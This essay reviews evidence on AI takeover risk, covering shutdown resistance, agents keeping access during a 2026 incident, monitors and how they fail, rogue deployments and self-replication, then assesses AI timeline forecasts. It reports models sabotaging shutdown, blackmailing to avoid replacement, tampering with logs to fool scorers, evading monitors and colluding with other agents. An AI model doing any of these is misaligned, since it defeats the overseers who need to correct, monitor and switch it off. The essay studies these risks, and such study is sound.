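The July incident provides some evidence about whether AI agents can keep their access to computer systems. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared software store after an outage, agents lost an earlier message board but had a new one working the same day. When Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by the 19th they had gained full control of a research cluster. No individual agent had to keep running for this to happen, since new agents could find a way in again.

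### Whether models resist being switched off

According to the argument from instrumental goals, a capable system will avoid being shut down because it can't finish its task once it is off. Researchers have tested language models for this tendency since at least 2022. The results of the best-known experiments, from 2025, depend heavily on the test setup.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

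Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions caused the resistance, because the model had been told both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the model that shutting down took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some other models still sometimes interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to, and that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. The experiments show that models can put a task before a shutdown order, but they are weak evidence that models value their own survival.

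*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test in which a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version of the test, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

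Critics object that researchers built such scenarios to leave the model few other options, then adjusted them until something alarming happened. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares this work with early attempts to teach apes language. It argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and were too quick to see human motives. These criticisms are a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts, because nobody knows how often a model in real use will meet such a situation.

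A model that does harmful things whenever it treats its surroundings as fake may also do them in real surroundings that it mistakes for fake ones, so its behaviour in contrived scenarios matters. In 2026, Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation and attacked real organisations. The incidents of that year weaken another common objection, that models misbehave in contrived scenarios because they can tell that nothing is at stake.

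Newer models do better on these tests. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that behaviour such as blackmail had almost disappeared, though the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand that they were in a simulation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped if the danger had been real.

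Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ruined their own runs to give the others information about the scorer, often because a "recruiter" had persuaded them to do so when they were near the end of their budget. The agents therefore did not behave as if they valued survival above everything. They did seek passwords, access and information that might be useful later, as the argument from instrumental goals predicts, but they did so for a shared project, which they sometimes put ahead of their own task.

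### Whether models can hide what they are doing

At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded in making a command appear to do something it hadn't done. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, though it warns that it could have missed more skillful ones. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The worst example was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

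This is only partly reassuring, because a method that hides cheating from a scorer might also hide sabotage from a person. In July, OpenAI also reported pausing a different internal model, which had in one case disguised its actions to evade a monitor.

OpenAI's agents didn't need to hide much. OpenAI began shutting them down on 19 July, 68 days after their first known message on 12 May. One of its teams had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage in July didn't know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to the suspicious activity, and that they decided the test could continue. The delay is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring at the time than about the models' ability to conceal anything.

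AI companies increasingly use other models to monitor their agents. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarises an earlier METR study, reports a catch rate of more than 80% in artificial scenarios. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses five in a row is about one in 3,000. But its mistakes may not be independent, because an argument that persuades a monitor once may persuade it every time. Anthropic used the records of its incidents to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

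### Whether models can hold on to power

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside an AI company without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to URIBurner, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very robust.

The events of July fit that description well. The agents ran their own project for days, but they depended on OpenAI's computers, and there is no sign that they could have continued without them. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the main model's weights.

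To survive a response like this, a model would have to keep copies running where its developer could not reach them. Most hacked computers lack the clusters of specialised chips that frontier models need to run at a useful speed. The copies would also have to spread faster than people removed them. If defenders found and deleted a fifth of the copies each day, every four remaining copies would have to create one more to keep the total steady. AISI's test measured how often a model broke into the network, but the network had no defenders, so the test couldn't measure how quickly people would have removed the model.

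In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could create separate running copies of themselves. The researchers had told the models to do so and supplied the computers, so they tested one skill needed for escape but not the ability to escape.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That ability would have helped in July, but it would be much less useful once someone had stolen a model's weights or a model had copied them elsewhere.

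Several parts of a takeover have never happened in any publicly reported case. No frontier model has kept itself running beyond its developer's reach or held on to a system for long while people were actively trying to remove it. None has pursued a secret aim of its own across many unrelated tasks, or gained enough money or influence to make people protect it.

### Why a low risk rating may not last

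Anthropic regularly estimates the risk that its models' misalignment will contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. But if a model were severely misaligned in this way, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

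METR reviewed this reasoning in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Evidence missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

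The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't redact anything. The rating covers only models up to 15 July, not the company's newer ones.

This kind of reassurance weakens as takeover attempts become more likely to succeed. Suppose a model that sees an opportunity has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover, and an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The combined chance is one in 100,000. If its successor is no more likely to try but an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the combined chance is one in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

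To get back to one in 100,000, the developer would have to show that the model would attempt a takeover less than once in 10,000 opportunities. Testing can't easily show this. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the required limit. Even that bound assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

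Developers also find it harder to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in open-ended work. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were warning that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A low rating based on what models can't do is less certain when tests can no longer find those limits.

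### What would change the estimate

The clearest sign of greater danger would be a model that kept its access while a competent security team tried to remove it. AISI could test for this by repeating Zero Energy with active defenders and timing how long each model lasted. A takeover would also look more likely if investigators found copies of a model running outside its developer's control, or agents deceiving people, rather than scorers, to protect a goal that persisted after their task ended. Another break-in during a badly isolated test should change the estimated likelihood of a takeover much less, since several companies have already shown that this can happen.

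Reassuring evidence would have to come from capable models. It would help if the next generation consistently stopped at the limits of its permissions, including when its reasoning showed that it believed the situation was real. Companies could also have one team secretly instruct agents to misbehave and see whether the usual monitors and staff caught them. An outside group would need access to the complete results, because a company could otherwise publish only its successes.

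Finally, companies could hold unannounced shutdown drills. A company would order its staff to stop every running agent. Outside investigators would then count the agents still running an hour later and any the company hadn't known about. If regular drills kept finding neither, even as models improved, people would have good evidence that they could still switch the systems off.

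## How well past forecasts have done

How long people have to build such controls depends on when much more capable systems arrive. AI researchers have been trying to predict that since the 1950s, and for most of that time they overestimated how fast AI would progress, though most forecasters since 2025 have underestimated it.

### Dates that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists both forecasts, along with Moravec's 1988 prediction that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

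Musk keeps moving his dates for when AI will surpass people. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he thought it would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year and no later than 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 forecast as missed. Even if Musk is right about 2027, he won't deserve much credit, because anyone who keeps predicting an event for the next year will eventually be right if it ever happens.

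These lists can't show how often AI forecasts fail, because their compilers chose which predictions to include. The Archive collects only predictions that failed or are still open. The Ledger covers the most prominent ones. Of the five it listed as settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true.

Some of the misses were also close. The Ledger marks Amodei wrong for predicting that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

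### How Kurzweil scored 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the year 2009 in detail. In 2010 he reviewed it and counted 147 predictions. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a total of 127, or 86%. He rated another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked two groups of volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from true to false. In the first group, of nine volunteers, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated the predictions less favorably, with 30% true and 57% false.

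Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil often wrote that something would be "common" or "typical" without giving a number. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a thing typical if nobody would be surprised to see it, while most people would use the word only if they'd be surprised not to see it. Under the looser definition, a technology needs only some users rather than most of the population.

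The score also depends on where one prediction ends and the next begins. Armstrong found 172 predictions where Kurzweil had counted 147. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two, but the passage would be a failure if it were counted as a single prediction.

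A forecast's score can depend heavily on how linked claims are counted. Suppose a book makes nine correct predictions and four false ones, and three of the false ones depend on the fourth. An author who counts the four linked predictions as one scores 9 out of 10, while a marker who counts them separately gives 9 out of 13, or 69%.

Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because many of the predictions were quite specific. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at grading his own predictions. That seems fair, though nobody had a comparable set of forecasts by other people from 1999.

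Kurzweil did worse over 20 years. When 34 volunteers rated his predictions for 2019, about half of their ratings were "false" and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, he had expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by then, but by his own later figures even the best chip of 2023 fell short.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. If so, his record supports his prediction for 2029, which is mainly about software, more than his prediction for 2045, when he expects microscopic robots in people's brains.

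The 2029 forecast can't be judged yet, but it no longer looks extreme. Some specialists now expect AI to match the best experts sooner, while the typical member of a large expert panel expects something similar around 2050. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on a more exact version of the forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two of the judges. Language models already pass shorter versions of the test, but a model could pass this one and still fall well short of the best experts at their own work.

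### Forecasts that came too late

The best recent record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site.

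Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts, and his own, with what happened. Like Kurzweil, he was grading himself, but most of his questions had numerical answers that anyone can check.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
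| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving that kind of problem by the end of 2027.

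Todd blames part of his error on misreading benchmark trends. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 8% a year later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 16%. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one.

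LEAP's members were still forecasting progress that was too slow in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. AISI had published results for that model in April, so part of the progress the panel failed to foresee had already happened.

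Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is close to the top of her original range but well below her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but it suggests that people can overcorrect after being surprised.

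Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in another survey, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right.

### What people forecast now

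The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts notes that the forecast dates for human-level AI were one to five decades earlier than in a nearly identical survey 14 months before. Such a large shift in so little time makes these forecasts a weak guide to timing.

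LEAP's survey of spring 2026 is more recent and its question more exact. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

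The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates, and it has changed them often. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have since added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was only their single most likely year. The group's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. One major reason was the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

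Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group then moved its dates earlier in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the December revision moved the most important input in the wrong direction.

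All of the group's forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

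The group has also graded its original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

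In November, other people also moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many who changed their minds were responding to evidence they should have taken into account months before, and worries that some have now overcorrected.

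Many of these changes of mind were responses to the same METR report, so they aren't independent evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed the report's findings but now thinks people are reacting to it too quickly. Many people who forecast later dates accept that AI research may soon be automated, but doubt that superintelligence will quickly follow, because developers may lack data about other kinds of work. METR's report has no evidence on that point. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

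### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The researcher survey shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Besides a question about every task, it included one about when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people.

| What has to happen | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
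| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 50% by 2047 |
| All occupations are fully automatable | The same survey | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% before 2028 |
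| A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Superintelligence could overthrow the government | Christiano, November 2026 (Patel) | One in three within a year |

The dates in the first two rows are 69 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. Logically, the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The gap must come from what the wording brings to mind. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture whole jobs, such as nursing, and think of everything that might get in the way.

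The AI Futures Project's dates are two decades earlier than LEAP's, mostly because the two disagree about how quickly automated research would lead to AI that is good at everything else. Definitions can't explain the gap, since the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard for ability, requiring AI to beat top experts and not just very good professionals. LEAP adds conditions on cost and commercial availability, and it held its survey six months before METR's report, but those differences might account for a few years, hardly for two decades.

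Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. LEAP asked its expert members what share of the panel would say that the AI of 2030 best matched a scenario of "rapid" progress, and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after critics objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that 23 in 100 members would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, even though most of the panel would then be certain to reject "rapid".

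People also use "timelines" for several different events. Mowshowitz's list includes AI taking over AI research, people losing the ability to change course, and AI visibly taking power. Someone could expect the first in 2027 without ever expecting the other two.

### What a record on benchmarks can tell us

Someone who has forecast benchmarks well probably understands the recent trend, which helps in predicting when AI will pass the next test, but a singularity would be an unprecedented break in that trend. Nobody has a record on intelligence explosions comparable to the one that superforecasters earned their title with on geopolitical questions. On those questions, they could learn from many similar cases and soon found out whether they were right.

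People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what comes next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Similarly, in February 2026 Cotra raised her forecast for the year-end time horizon more than fourfold but kept her probability of AI research being fully automated by then at about 10%.

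A single date won't settle the argument unless the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.9 to one (95% against 50%). If the first forecaster said 50% again in each of the next two years, the second stuck to 5%, and superintelligence still hadn't arrived, the combined evidence would favour the second by about seven to one.

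Forecasts about the pace of research could help settle the matter sooner. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. With so few people, one or two changed answers could have moved either figure. Fourteen months later, the plausible range of METR's estimate for Anthropic already extended to a threefold speedup. Both forecasts now look too low, although that estimate covers only one company.
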